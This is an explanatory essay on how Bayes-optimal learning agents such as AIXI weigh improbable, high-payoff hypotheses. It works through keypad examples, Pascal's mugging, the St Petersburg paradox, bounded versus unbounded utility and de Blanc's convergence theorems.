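# Exploration driven by improbable hypotheses that promise large payoffs for specific action sequences

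## What is the problem, in plain terms?

An agent that learns by acting, whether a person, an animal or a program, has to divide its time between using what it already knows and finding out more. Some possibilities it could investigate are very improbable but would be enormously valuable if true. For example, suppose an agent has steady work that earns one unit of reward per step, and next to it is a keypad with ten digits. Nobody has explained the keypad, but the agent thinks it just possible that some ten-press code gives an enormous reward. Each attempt takes ten steps, in which the agent could have earned ten units by working. There are ten billion codes, and trying them all at one press per second would take more than three thousand years.

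Each code gives rise to a *long-shot hypothesis*, an improbable account of the world in which one particular sequence of actions brings a very large payoff. There are more than ten billion of these hypotheses, because the code may also have eleven digits, or work only when the agent enters it twice, or only on Tuesdays. Decision theorists and AI researchers want to know when an agent should spend effort on these hypotheses, and whether a perfectly consistent reasoner could end up spending all its effort on them.

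### The agent and its beliefs

Theorists describe the agent's situation as a loop in which, at every step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of idealised learners, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) call the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far the *history*, and a rule that picks the next action from the history a *policy*. A *hypothesis*, or environment, specifies how probable each observation and reward is after any sequence of actions. "Code 4839201756 pays a million" is shorthand for a hypothesis that also specifies the rest of the agent's world.

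The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it gives each of many hypotheses a probability, called its weight. The weights before any evidence are the *prior*, and the weights afterwards are the *posterior*. To update them, the agent uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight $w_\nu$ of each hypothesis $\nu$ by $\nu(e)$, the probability of the latest observation $e$ under that hypothesis, then divides by $\xi(e)$, the probability of $e$ under the weighted mixture $\xi$ of all the hypotheses. In symbols, $w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$.

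Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.99, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by one per cent, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 100. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. At 0.99, the next 459 steps hold 99 per cent of the weight, which gives the agent time for about 46 codes.

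Utility is whatever the agent cares about, which in the simplest case is the reward itself. A policy's *expected utility* is the discounted total utility it would collect under each hypothesis, averaged using the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses as weights. A *Bayes-optimal agent* follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. It compares whole plans, including what it would learn along the way and how it would respond.

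That last feature is how a Bayes-optimal agent chooses between *exploiting*, which means continuing with the best course it knows, and *exploring*. Exploring gives up reward the agent could have now, as Leike notes. It can also lead into a *trap*, a situation the agent cannot leave and in which its prospects stay poor. The benefit of exploring is the *value of information*, the amount by which expected utility rises because the agent can look first and choose afterwards. This value is zero if no possible result would change what the agent does next. The agent's plan already includes the value of information, so the agent needs no separate urge to experiment. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that accompanies the survey, describes the point at which a Bayesian agent stops exploring because it judges its present policy good enough and the expected payoff from further exploration too small.

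### The complexity prior and AIXI

So the keypad agent's behaviour depends on the weights it starts with. One well-studied way to set them is the *complexity prior*, a numerical form of Occam's razor. It expresses each hypothesis as a binary computer program and assigns it a weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest such program. This is roughly the chance of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. A typical ten-digit code takes about 33 bits to write down, so the hypothesis that this particular code earns the reward gets about one ten-billionth the weight of the general hypothesis that some code does. Codes with a pattern, such as ten zeros, get more weight because a short program can print them. No computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero.

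*AIXI* is the Bayes-optimal agent that uses a complexity prior over all computable environments. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined its next action by a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, reads

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}.$$

Here $q$ runs over every program that, given the agent's past actions, would have produced exactly its past observations and rewards; $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The letter $p$ runs over the policies that fit the history and take action $a$ next, and $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that policy $p$ would collect from environment $q$ from now up to the horizon. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, receives the next observation, discards the programs that predicted it incorrectly, and repeats the calculation. The sum is uncomputable, so no actual computer can do this,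 and AIXI serves as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though some may beat it in particular environments.

Hutter's definition limits every reward to between zero and a fixed maximum. Without that maximum, an agent of this kind runs into a puzzle that philosophers now discuss independently of AIXI.

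### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's wager is the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life. Yudkowsky (2007) looked for a finite version in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many layers high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. Yet a very short program can compute 3^^^^3. The stranger's story is complicated and has a tiny prior probability, but that probability is nowhere near as small as 3^^^^3 is large, so their product is still astronomical. *Pascal's mugging* now refers to any case in which a tiny probability of a vast finite payoff dominates an expected-utility calculation.

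Yudkowsky had an artificial reasoner in mind. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a program that weights each hypothesis by its complexity and multiplies that weight by the utility at stake would pay. Yudkowsky admitted to having no satisfactory explanation for why it shouldn't.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a larger repayment later. Pascal refuses every ordinary offer because the larger the promised sum, the less likely he is to receive it. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger would keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. If the mugger offers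 1,000 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is 100 days, less the one given up. Pascal's utility is unbounded, and he neither discounts the future nor minds risk, so he hands over the wallet.

The two versions locate the problem differently. Bostrom's Pascal states his probability before he hears the size of the promise, and he could have escaped by stating a lower one afterwards. Yudkowsky (2013) objects in *Pascal's Muggle* that a quintillion days is too small to cause real trouble, since one can reasonably give a random stranger's magic powers odds worse than one in a quintillion. The difficulty he meant starts with numbers such as 10 to the power of a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros), which are too large to be offset by any probability that shrinks exponentially with a hypothesis's length. At that point the sums used to calculate expected utility may fail to converge.

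### Why no mugger is needed

An early reader of the 2007 post objected with an example similar to the keypad. Typing QWERTYUIOP might cause boundless suffering in some world outside this one. People type it anyway, because they have no reason to think that outcome likelier than an equally boundless benefit, and the two cancel. Another reader answered that a mugger's words do make the promised outcome likelier than its opposite, since people keep their promises more often than they would by chance. If only a mugger's words could upset the balance, an agent that met no muggers would be safe.

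The hypotheses would have to cancel exactly. Yudkowsky pointed out that when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, the smallest leftover difference between the probabilities determines the agent's choice. The balance would also have to survive every later observation, and a complexity prior guarantees neither condition. "The scariest version of Pascal's mugging is the mugger-less one," wrote a commenter called Kindly under Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013), because countless hypotheses predict wonderful results for some odd course of action before anybody has spoken. Yudkowsky came to regret that the original post had left this unclear. The mugger adds a little evidence for one hypothesis that the agent already had. In the keypad case, nobody makes a promise, and the possible payoffs come from the agent's own hypotheses.

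### What exploration adds

Bostrom's Pascal faces a single offer: he pays tonight and learns tomorrow whether he has been robbed. An agent with a keypad faces a long series of offers and can check each one as it goes, which helps it in some ways and makes it more vulnerable in others.

The agent can learn from failures, since in a world without randomness a single contradictory observation eliminates a hypothesis. When a code does nothing, the agent's probability that the keypad is dead goes up. Its probability for each untried code also rises slightly, because the failed code's probability is redistributed among the remaining hypotheses. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern, describes the same tension among muggers. If a perverse god has sent out many muggers and exactly one of them will pay, each one who fails to pay makes the others more credible. If the prize may never go to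 anybody, the odds can worsen as the deadline nears. Which of these an agent should believe depends on its prior.

Successes can be repeated. If a code yields 1,000 units every time, the agent earns a hundred times its wage for as long as it keeps pressing, so for a patient agent one lucky find can make up for a very long run of failures. Repetition also undermines the argument that possible gains and losses cancel out, a problem that doesn't arise in a one-off mugging. Suppose a button either always brings a gain or always brings an equal loss, and the two are equally likely. If the agent can press only once, the press has an expected value of zero. If it can press again, it can continue after a gain and stop after a loss, so the first press has positive expected value, provided the agent can recover from a loss.

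The agent is vulnerable because another hypothesis can replace each one it refutes. A failed attempt refutes "this code gives a reward now" but not "this code gives a reward the second time." If the reward is partly random, even the original hypothesis survives in a weaker form, since a keypad that rewards the right code one time in a thousand will seem not to work for a long time. Each replacement tends to need a slightly longer program and so starts with less weight, but there is always another. Gwern's essay observes that someone who falls for the same mugger every night can keep paying until they are broke. The keypad agent could likewise use up its resources, following a different hypothesis each time.

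### Two senses of waste

Suppose the keypad is in fact connected to nothing. Every press is then a waste, measured against the true environment. The technical term for this waste is *regret*, which Leike defines as the expected reward of the best policy for the actual environment minus the expected reward of the policy the agent followed. Each press adds one unit to the agent's regret.

No agent can avoid regret in every environment. In one of Hutter's examples, which is close to the keypad, exactly one of N possible outputs is correct, and the agent can find it only by trying them in some order. Whatever the order, there is an environment in which the first N − 1 attempts fail. An agent may even accept regret knowingly. In an example of Leike's, with numbers added, one slot machine always pays 0.99. Of a hundred others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which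 one pays. Over a hundred pulls, an agent that stays with the first machine loses one unit compared with someone who knows the best machine, while an agent that searches for the best machine loses about fifty. With a discount factor of 0.98 or lower, staying with the first machine is Bayes-optimal, even though the agent is certain that a better one exists.

Effort can also be a waste by the agent's own beliefs. This happens when some other policy had a higher expected utility under the agent's own prior and the agent passed it over. A Bayes-optimal agent never does so, since the definition rules it out. Hutter suggests that one may regard AIXI as "optimal by construction" for this reason, much as statisticians accept the Bayesian solution to slot-machine problems. If such an agent spends a century at a dead keypad, its arithmetic is in order. The critic has to argue that it gave the codes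 too much prior probability or set too high a value on the fortune. (A more radical critic could reject the maximising of expected utility altogether.)

How much an agent explores can depend heavily on its prior. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the amount of exploration that counts as Bayes-optimal "varies wildly", and some priors stop an agent from exploring at all. Hutter had expected AIXI to prove universally optimal, but Leike concluded that it is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but accepts that a badly chosen prior can stop it from ever learning to act well. Two agents with the same job, keypad and liking for reward may therefore behave quite differently. One may never touch a digit while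 the other works through the list for centuries, and neither is making a mistake by its own beliefs.

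## When is an unlikely promise worth testing?

A smaller keypad makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose it has four buttons and every code is ten presses long, which makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 codes. The agent earns a baseline reward of 1 per step at its job and nothing while it presses buttons. It gives a probability of 0.01 to the idea that exactly one code releases a prize, and 0.99 to the idea that the keypad is dead. It has no reason to prefer any code to any other. The keypad clears itself after every ten presses, so each test takes ten steps. (If it responded to the last ten presses instead, a well-arranged string of 1,048,585 presses would cover every code, and the search would be about ten times cheaper.)

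The keypad figures, the threshold for a single test and the limit on loss below were calculated for this report from the definitions already given. The few parts taken from the literature are credited to named works.

### One prize and a million codes

Each code has a probability of 0.01/1,048,576, or about 9.5 in a billion. A test costs ten units of wages. Leaving discounting aside for the moment, a test pays for itself if the probability times the prize exceeds 10, so the prize has to exceed

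$$\frac{10 \times 1{,}048{,}576}{0.01} \approx 1.05 \text{ billion}.$$

At one step per second, that is about 33 years' wages.

Suppose the prize is bigger than that, and the agent tries a code and nothing happens. After k failures, the probability that the next code works is

$$p_k = \frac{0.01}{1{,}048{,}576 - 0.01k}.$$

The denominator shrinks as k grows, so every failure makes each remaining code slightly more probable. By the time only one code is left, its probability has risen from 9.54 to 9.63 in a billion. Meanwhile, the probability that the keypad works at all falls to half a per cent when the agent has tried half the codes, and to below one in a hundred million when one code remains.

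During a failing search, the chance that the next attempt succeeds can rise while the total chance of success falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses this combination, which people find odd. In a version of the puzzle from Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a document is in one of eight desk drawers with probability 0.8, and otherwise somewhere else. After k empty drawers, the probability that it is in the desk is (8 − k)/(10 − k), which falls from 0.8 to one third when a single drawer is left. The probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − k), which rises from one tenth to one third. With the keypad, each failed code raises the next code's chance much less, because the agent was almost sure from the start that the keypad was dead.

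So if the first test is worthwhile, every later one is too. Even after a million failures, the time already spent doesn't affect the calculation, and the next code is a slightly better bet than the first one was. The agent will therefore continue until it finds the prize or has tried every code. Trying them all takes 10,485,760 steps, or about four months at one press per second.

A Bayes-optimal agent will start searching even if the prize is a little below 1.05 billion, because it compares whole plans and can only reach the later, slightly better bets by making the earlier ones. A full search that stops on success takes 1,043,333 tests on average, so it breaks even at a prize of about 1.043 billion. With a prize of 1.1 billion, the expected winnings are 11 million and the expected cost is 10.4 million, so the agent searches, although it is 99 per cent sure that it will find nothing and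 lose 10.5 million units.

This relentlessness depends on the probability being spread evenly across the codes. A complexity prior gives more weight to codes with a pattern. Suppose half of the 0.01 goes to 100 patterned codes and the other half to all the others. Testing a patterned code is then worthwhile for any prize above 200,000, but testing an ordinary one is worthwhile only if the prize is above about 2.1 billion. With the same prize of 1.1 billion, the agent tries the 100 patterned codes, loses 1,000 units and goes back to work. Its search is ten thousand times shorter than before, even though it started with the same total probability that some code yields the prize.

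Failures can also be discouraging. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a case with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this time never coming, 1/4 to the better reward being there from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to later times, with less weight on each successive one. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

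Never experimenting is worth 0.5, while a single try at the start is worth 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, it can eliminate every starting time up to 100, and the probability that the better reward will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the agent gets by leaving the action alone, so it never tries again. The same bound already rules out another try after a failure at step 9. The failure at step 100 refutes a hundred hypotheses at once, whereas a failure on the keypad refutes only one in a million.

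According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI too stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, unlike agents that receive a bonus for novelty whether or not it proves useful. But the certainty required can be high. An agent that is 99 per cent certain the keypad is dead will still spend four months trying codes if the prize is large and the codes are all alike.

### The threshold for a single test

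A billion-unit prize is possible only because nothing so far limits the reward per step. Suppose instead that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in most of the theory of universal agents. Let g be the discount factor and r the baseline reward. If a code of n presses is real, it brings a reward of 1 at every later step.

An agent that just keeps working collects a discounted total of r/(1 − g). An agent that tests the code earns nothing for n steps. After that, it gets 1 per step with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it returns to its job. Its expected total is

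$$\frac{g^{n}\,[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,]}{1-g}.$$

Testing is the better plan when this exceeds r/(1 − g), which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{r\,(g^{-n} - 1)}{1-r}.$$

The factor g^(−n) − 1 measures the loss from the delay. The ratio r/(1 − r) compares what the agent gives up at each step with what it could gain. For a code of ten presses, the lowest probability that justifies a test is as follows.

| Baseline reward | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 | g = 0.999 | g = 0.9999 |
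|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | never | 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.0090 |

"Never" means that trying the code wouldn't be worth the wait even if the agent knew it was genuine. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as an immediate one, so an agent already earning half the maximum does better by continuing as it is.

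For patient agents the threshold is close to n(1 − g) × r/(1 − r), so an agent that looks ten times as far ahead will test codes that are ten times less probable. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, make the general point that a low discount factor justifies little exploration, because the agent heavily discounts whatever it could later do with the knowledge, and that a factor close to 1 justifies much more.

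When rewards are capped, a payoff can be enormous only if it lasts a very long time, and the agent has to care about nearly all of that time. Whether a code is worth testing now depends on the agent's patience instead of the size of the prize. Each code on the four-button keypad has a probability of 9.5 in a billion. With a baseline of 0.5, such a code passes the threshold only if the discount factor g is within about one billionth of 1. The total weight of the agent's future, 1/(1 − g), is then about 1.05 billion steps, the same number as the smallest worthwhile prize.

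The threshold applies to one code tested alone, and a search of several codes can be worthwhile even if no single test is. Suppose the agent is certain that exactly one of 14 codes works, with a baseline of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. Each code has a probability of 0.071, below the 0.106 in the table. A full search is still worth 0.510, compared with 0.5 for working forever, because each failure noticeably improves the odds of the remaining codes. With 15 codes, the search is worth only 0.491 and the agent leaves the keypad alone. When the agent is nearly certain that the keypad is dead, as in the million-code case, failures improve the odds so little that the single-test threshold is accurate enough.

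When an agent's baseline is zero, the threshold is also zero. The agent gives up nothing by pressing buttons, so it will test any code it gives a positive probability, however small. It tries the most likely codes first and has no reason to stop if they all fail. This assumes that a wrong code only wastes time, so it doesn't cover codes that might do harm.

A comfortable agent may therefore ignore the keypad without having disproved that it hides a prize. While the agent works, the hypotheses that the keypad is dead and that it hides a prize predict its daily wage equally well, so the evidence never favors one over the other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes this as a general feature of AIXI, which learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not the value of those it doesn't. Cohen and colleagues give a human example. As a child, one of them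 wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something huge.

An agent may start testing a hypothesis it had ignored, even without new evidence for it. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a particular code a probability of 0.01. It ignores the code when its baseline reward is 0.5, but starts trying it if the baseline falls below about 0.086. The probability it gives the code hasn't changed, but it now has less to lose by trying. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent's prior makes it expect ruin if it ever departs from a fixed routine. The agent keeps to the routine as long as its expected future reward stays above a chosen small level, and may depart from it once the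 expected reward falls below that level.

### A limit on the loss

Both calculations so far dealt with one simple kind of long-shot hypothesis. A real agent could hold endlessly many of other kinds. But the total reward a Bayes-optimal agent can lose because of long-shot hypotheses of all kinds is limited, however many there are.

Let ε be the total weight of the agent's long-shot hypotheses. The remaining weight, 1 − ε, belongs to the ordinary environment, in which the keypad does nothing. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest total value that any policy could collect under any of the hypotheses. For a policy π, let O(π) be its expected total value in the ordinary environment, and let L(π) be the weighted average of its expected total values under the long-shot hypotheses.

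A policy's expected utility under a weighted mixture of hypotheses is the weighted average of its expected utilities under each hypothesis. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* takes this result from Hutter's earlier work and uses it in its proofs. The agent's expected total for any policy π is therefore (1 − ε)O(π) + εL(π).

Compare the Bayes-optimal policy, π*, with the best policy for the ordinary environment, π₀, which never touches the keypad. By definition, π* is at least as good as π₀ by the agent's own reckoning:

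$$(1-\varepsilon)\,O(\pi^{*}) + \varepsilon\,L(\pi^{*}) \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\,O(\pi_0) + \varepsilon\,L(\pi_0).$$

Moving the ordinary terms to one side and dividing by 1 − ε gives

$$O(\pi_0) - O(\pi^{*}) \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\bigl[L(\pi^{*}) - L(\pi_0)\bigr] \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon B}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The left-hand side is the agent's average loss if the world is ordinary. The agent accepts this loss only in return for gains under the improbable hypotheses. Those gains are at most B, and the agent weights them in proportion to ε.

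The loss in the keypad example comes very close to this limit. Suppose the prize is just above the break-even point of 1.043 billion and the agent lives exactly long enough for a full search. The agent earns the most if the first code works and it spends the rest of its life at its job. In the worst case, it earns nothing. The range B is therefore about 1.054 billion, and with ε = 0.01 the limit is 10.64 million. A fruitless search loses 10.49 million, so no general formula could be much tighter.

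With rewards between 0 and 1, B can't exceed 1/(1 − g). An agent that gives its long-shot hypotheses a total weight of 0.01 therefore loses at most about one per cent of the greatest total reward it could collect. At a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 1.01 units out of 100. If the agent's job yields 0.5 per step, it loses at most about two per cent of its expected total. If the job yields less than about 0.01 per step, the agent can lose everything it would have collected, because that total is no more than about 1.01 units.

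Endless replacement hypotheses are therefore less worrying. Splitting "some code pays" into a million codes, or into infinitely many stranger variants, leaves ε unchanged, because the probabilities of the variants must add up to the probability of the original hypothesis. A Bayes-optimal agent may test one variant after another for a very long time, but its expected lifetime loss stays within the limit set by its initial prior.

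This reassurance depends partly on ε being small, which nothing guarantees. The complexity prior gives every computable long-shot hypothesis some weight, and their total weight depends on the programming language used to measure program length. An agent with ε = 0.5 could lose everything, a loss of B.

Another is that the limit covers the ordinary environment as a whole. In the keypad example this is a single hypothesis, but an agent like AIXI divides its ordinary weight among countless hypotheses about how the world works, and the limit then applies to the average loss across them. If the true environment has weight w, the guarantee for that environment alone is (1 − w)B/w, which exceeds B and guarantees nothing once w is below one half. Experience helps, because the same argument can be repeated at any time with the posterior in place of the prior, and the posterior weight of the true environment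 tends to grow. But it grows only at the expense of hypotheses that the agent's experience can refute, and an agent that hasn't touched the keypad can't refute rival hypotheses about what the keypad does.

The proof also relies on the agent choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. An agent that picks its actions by another rule can lose more. B must also be finite, because with no upper limit on payoffs the right-hand side is infinite however small ε is.

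### Do opposite hypotheses cancel?

All of this assumes that an unknown code can only help or do nothing. If it can also do harm, then by the QWERTYUIOP argument an equally likely loss cancels each possible gain.

The argument is sound for a single trial. Suppose an unfamiliar button may be live, and a live button is equally likely to add or subtract 100 units. Pressing it takes one step, in which the agent could have earned 1 unit by working. If the agent can press only once, the possible gain and loss cancel, so a press has an expected value of −1 no matter how likely the button is to be live.

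Now suppose the agent can press up to 50 times, and a live button either gives 100 every time or takes 100 every time. An agent that gains on the first press keeps pressing and makes 5,000 units in 50 steps, 4,950 more than it would have earned at work. An agent that loses on the first press goes back to work and ends up 101 units worse off. The average of these two outcomes is a gain of about 2,425. If the button is dead, the agent finds out after one press and loses one unit. The first press is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a live button is above about 1 in 2,400.

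If the agent were certain that the button was live, the harmful version would have to be 49 times as likely as the helpful one before the agent would leave it alone. In general, this ratio is close to the number of presses available, so a patient agent may still test an unknown button even if it strongly suspects that most of them are harmful.

The effect occurs only if the agent can learn from one press and act on what it learns. If each press had an independent result, the agent would learn nothing about the next press from a good first one, and every press would be worth −1. The effect also disappears if the damage comes all at once and the agent cannot recover from it, because stopping afterward is too late.

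Guez and colleagues built a more realistic example from a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour. At every step, a program encountered a random mushroom and could eat it or ignore it. Eating an edible mushroom gained 5 points, eating a poisonous one lost 15, and ignoring a mushroom gained nothing. Since 51.8 per cent of the mushrooms were edible, eating one at random lost 4.6 points on average.

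Guez and his colleagues gave the program a general statistical model of how attributes and edibility might be related, and had it plan ahead by simulating what it might learn. They set the discount factor to 0.97 and measured the program's results after 150 steps. Even when it started with no examples, it ended with a positive return. It could use what it learned from one mushroom to judge similar ones, eat the kinds that seemed safe and leave the rest. The method only approximates Bayes-optimal planning, and the statistical model didn't match how the data were generated, so the advantage of repeating choices that turn out well and abandoning those that don't doesn't seem to require exact planning or a correct model.

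Cancellation also requires the opposing probabilities to be equal. Yudkowsky's point that nobody should expect an exact balance applies to the keypad case as well as the mugger. One commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that even the QWERTYUIOP example might not be perfectly neutral, because if the world were a simulation, its operator might have put that idea into someone's head for a reason.

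Another commenter, Andrew, objected that Yudkowsky had arbitrarily assumed that the difference favoured paying the mugger, when it might favour refusing. "Let the differential be negative. Same problem," Yudkowsky replied. An agent that acted on a tiny difference in the other direction would go to absurd lengths to avoid an action rather than to perform it. This would disrupt its life just as badly if the action were something as ordinary as typing.

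The sign of the difference matters more when the agent is free to ignore the keypad. The agent may press a code if the difference is positive, and loses nothing by not pressing if it is negative. With a million codes, there will probably be some differences of each sign, and the agent can choose to test only the codes where the difference is positive. So the good and bad possibilities would have to balance for each code separately, not just across the keypad as a whole.

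The larger the promised prize, the more closely the probabilities of gain and loss must match to stop the agent from testing. In the example of the million codes with a single prize, suppose each code also has an opposite hypothesis, on which it brings a loss of the same size. Under a complexity prior, if the harmful hypothesis takes one more bit to describe than the helpful one, it has half the weight. It then offsets half of the expected gain, so the prize needed to justify a test only doubles, from 1.05 billion to 2.1 billion. To stop the agent from testing codes for a prize of a trillion, the two probabilities would have to agree to within about one part in a thousand. For a prize of 10^15, the margin would be one part in a million.

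## What goes wrong when promised payoffs have no upper limit?

If payoffs have no upper limit, any imbalance between opposite hypotheses, however small, can draw the agent away from its task when the promised payoff is large enough, and the limit on the agent's total loss no longer holds. Mathematicians discovered the simplest case three hundred years ago in a coin-tossing game now known as the St. Petersburg paradox.

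### The St Petersburg game

A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n dollars, so the prize is 2 dollars for heads on the first flip, 4 on the second and 8 on the third. The chance that the first head comes on flip n is 1/2^n. Every possible length of the game therefore adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$$

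The sum grows without limit, so an agent that maximises expected winnings would pay any finite price to play once, even though it would win 4 dollars or less three times out of four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in a letter of 1713, with a die instead of a coin. The paradox takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel analysed it in 1738.

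Cramér, another mathematician, had replied to Nicolaus in 1728 that an extra coin does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If the value of money grows as its square root, Cramér's version of the game, which starts with a prize of one coin, is worth only about 2.9 coins. But raising the prizes enough to make up for the declining value of each extra coin restores the paradox. Modern versions therefore pay 2^n units of utility.

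Every prize in the St Petersburg game is finite, but the average prize is infinite. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anybody who offers the game is lying, because no bank has unlimited funds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hájek and Smithson's reply that the agent's expected utility is still infinite if it assigns any probability above zero to the offer being genuine. An agent with a keypad faces the same problem without an offer if it thinks it possible that entering one of the codes would start a St Petersburg game.

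Even so, the sum grows slowly. If the bank has 1.1 billion dollars, it can cover 30 flips, so the game is worth about 30 dollars. If the bank had a googol dollars, the game would be worth only about 332 dollars.

### Why a complexity prior is worse

A complexity prior halves a hypothesis's probability with each extra bit of program, much as the St Petersburg game halves the probability each time the prize doubles. Suppose for simplicity that there is one long-shot hypothesis of each length. If payoffs grew as the square of the length, the expected payoff would be finite. If they doubled with each bit, it would be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Whether the expected payoff is finite therefore depends on how fast payoffs can grow as programs get longer.

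Promised payoffs can grow faster than any computable formula. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky worried that the usual versions of Occam's razor count the length of a program but ignore the time and memory it needs, so a wager can "grow in size much faster than it grows in complexity". Computer scientists call the extreme case the *busy beaver*, the program that runs longest before stopping among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. They usually write these programs as Turing machines, simple idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape.

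The longest-running six-rule machine known in 1964 stopped after 436 steps. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* lists the record holder as a machine that a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that mxdys had broken the record twice in nine days, and that the new results made the previous bound, from 2022, look "positively puny". The 2022 bound was already far too large to write out in digits.

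The six-rule machine has 12 instructions with 25 possible forms each, so about 56 bits are enough to specify it. A hypothesis that promises a payoff equal to the machine's running time needs those 56 bits, plus some fixed overhead for running the machine and describing the rest of the world. The 56 bits make the hypothesis about 70 quadrillion times less probable, but the running time is so large that dividing it by 70 quadrillion, and again for the overhead, hardly changes it. This single hypothesis therefore contributes more to the agent's expected utility than a St Petersburg game with a googol dollars in the bank.

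Payoffs that grow much more slowly than this can still leave an agent without a best choice. Suppose the four-button keypad accepts codes of any length, listed from shortest to longest. The agent gives code n a probability of 0.01/2^n and expects it to pay 4^n if it is real. The expected payoff from testing code n is then 0.01 × 2^n, which is about 10 for the tenth code, 10,000 for the twentieth and 10 million for the thirtieth. Later codes take more presses, but even the thousandth needs only five, so whichever code the agent considers trying first, there is a better one further down the list.

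### De Blanc's theorems

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) proved that this difficulty is general. In its model, the agent gives the environment a whole number and receives another, which determines the agent's utility. The agent has already tested finitely many inputs. It assigns a positive probability to every computable function that fits those tests, and some program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some computable function with no upper limit.

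Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of any untested input doesn't converge. If the utility function is bounded, the sum always converges. So for an agent of this kind, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as AIXI does. The assumptions about the prior are much the same, with every computable environment having a positive probability with a computable lower bound. Utility now depends on the agent's whole sequence of perceptions and must be *computably unbounded from above*. This means that a program can sometimes compute, from a finite stretch of perceptions, a lower bound on utility that holds whatever happens later, and that these lower bounds have no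 upper limit. For example, if utility is the highest balance the agent ever sees in its account, a balance of a million guarantees a utility of at least a million.

De Blanc proved that if utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

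Discounting alone doesn't solve the problem. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, so a reward three times as large makes up for the delay. Discounting puts a finite limit on the total reward only if each step's reward has a cap, or if the largest possible reward grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it.

### How the proof works

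De Blanc looks for a series of environments whose payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs before stopping. (This function B is unrelated to the range B in the limit on the agent's loss.) For any computable function f, B(j) exceeds f(j) for infinitely many j.

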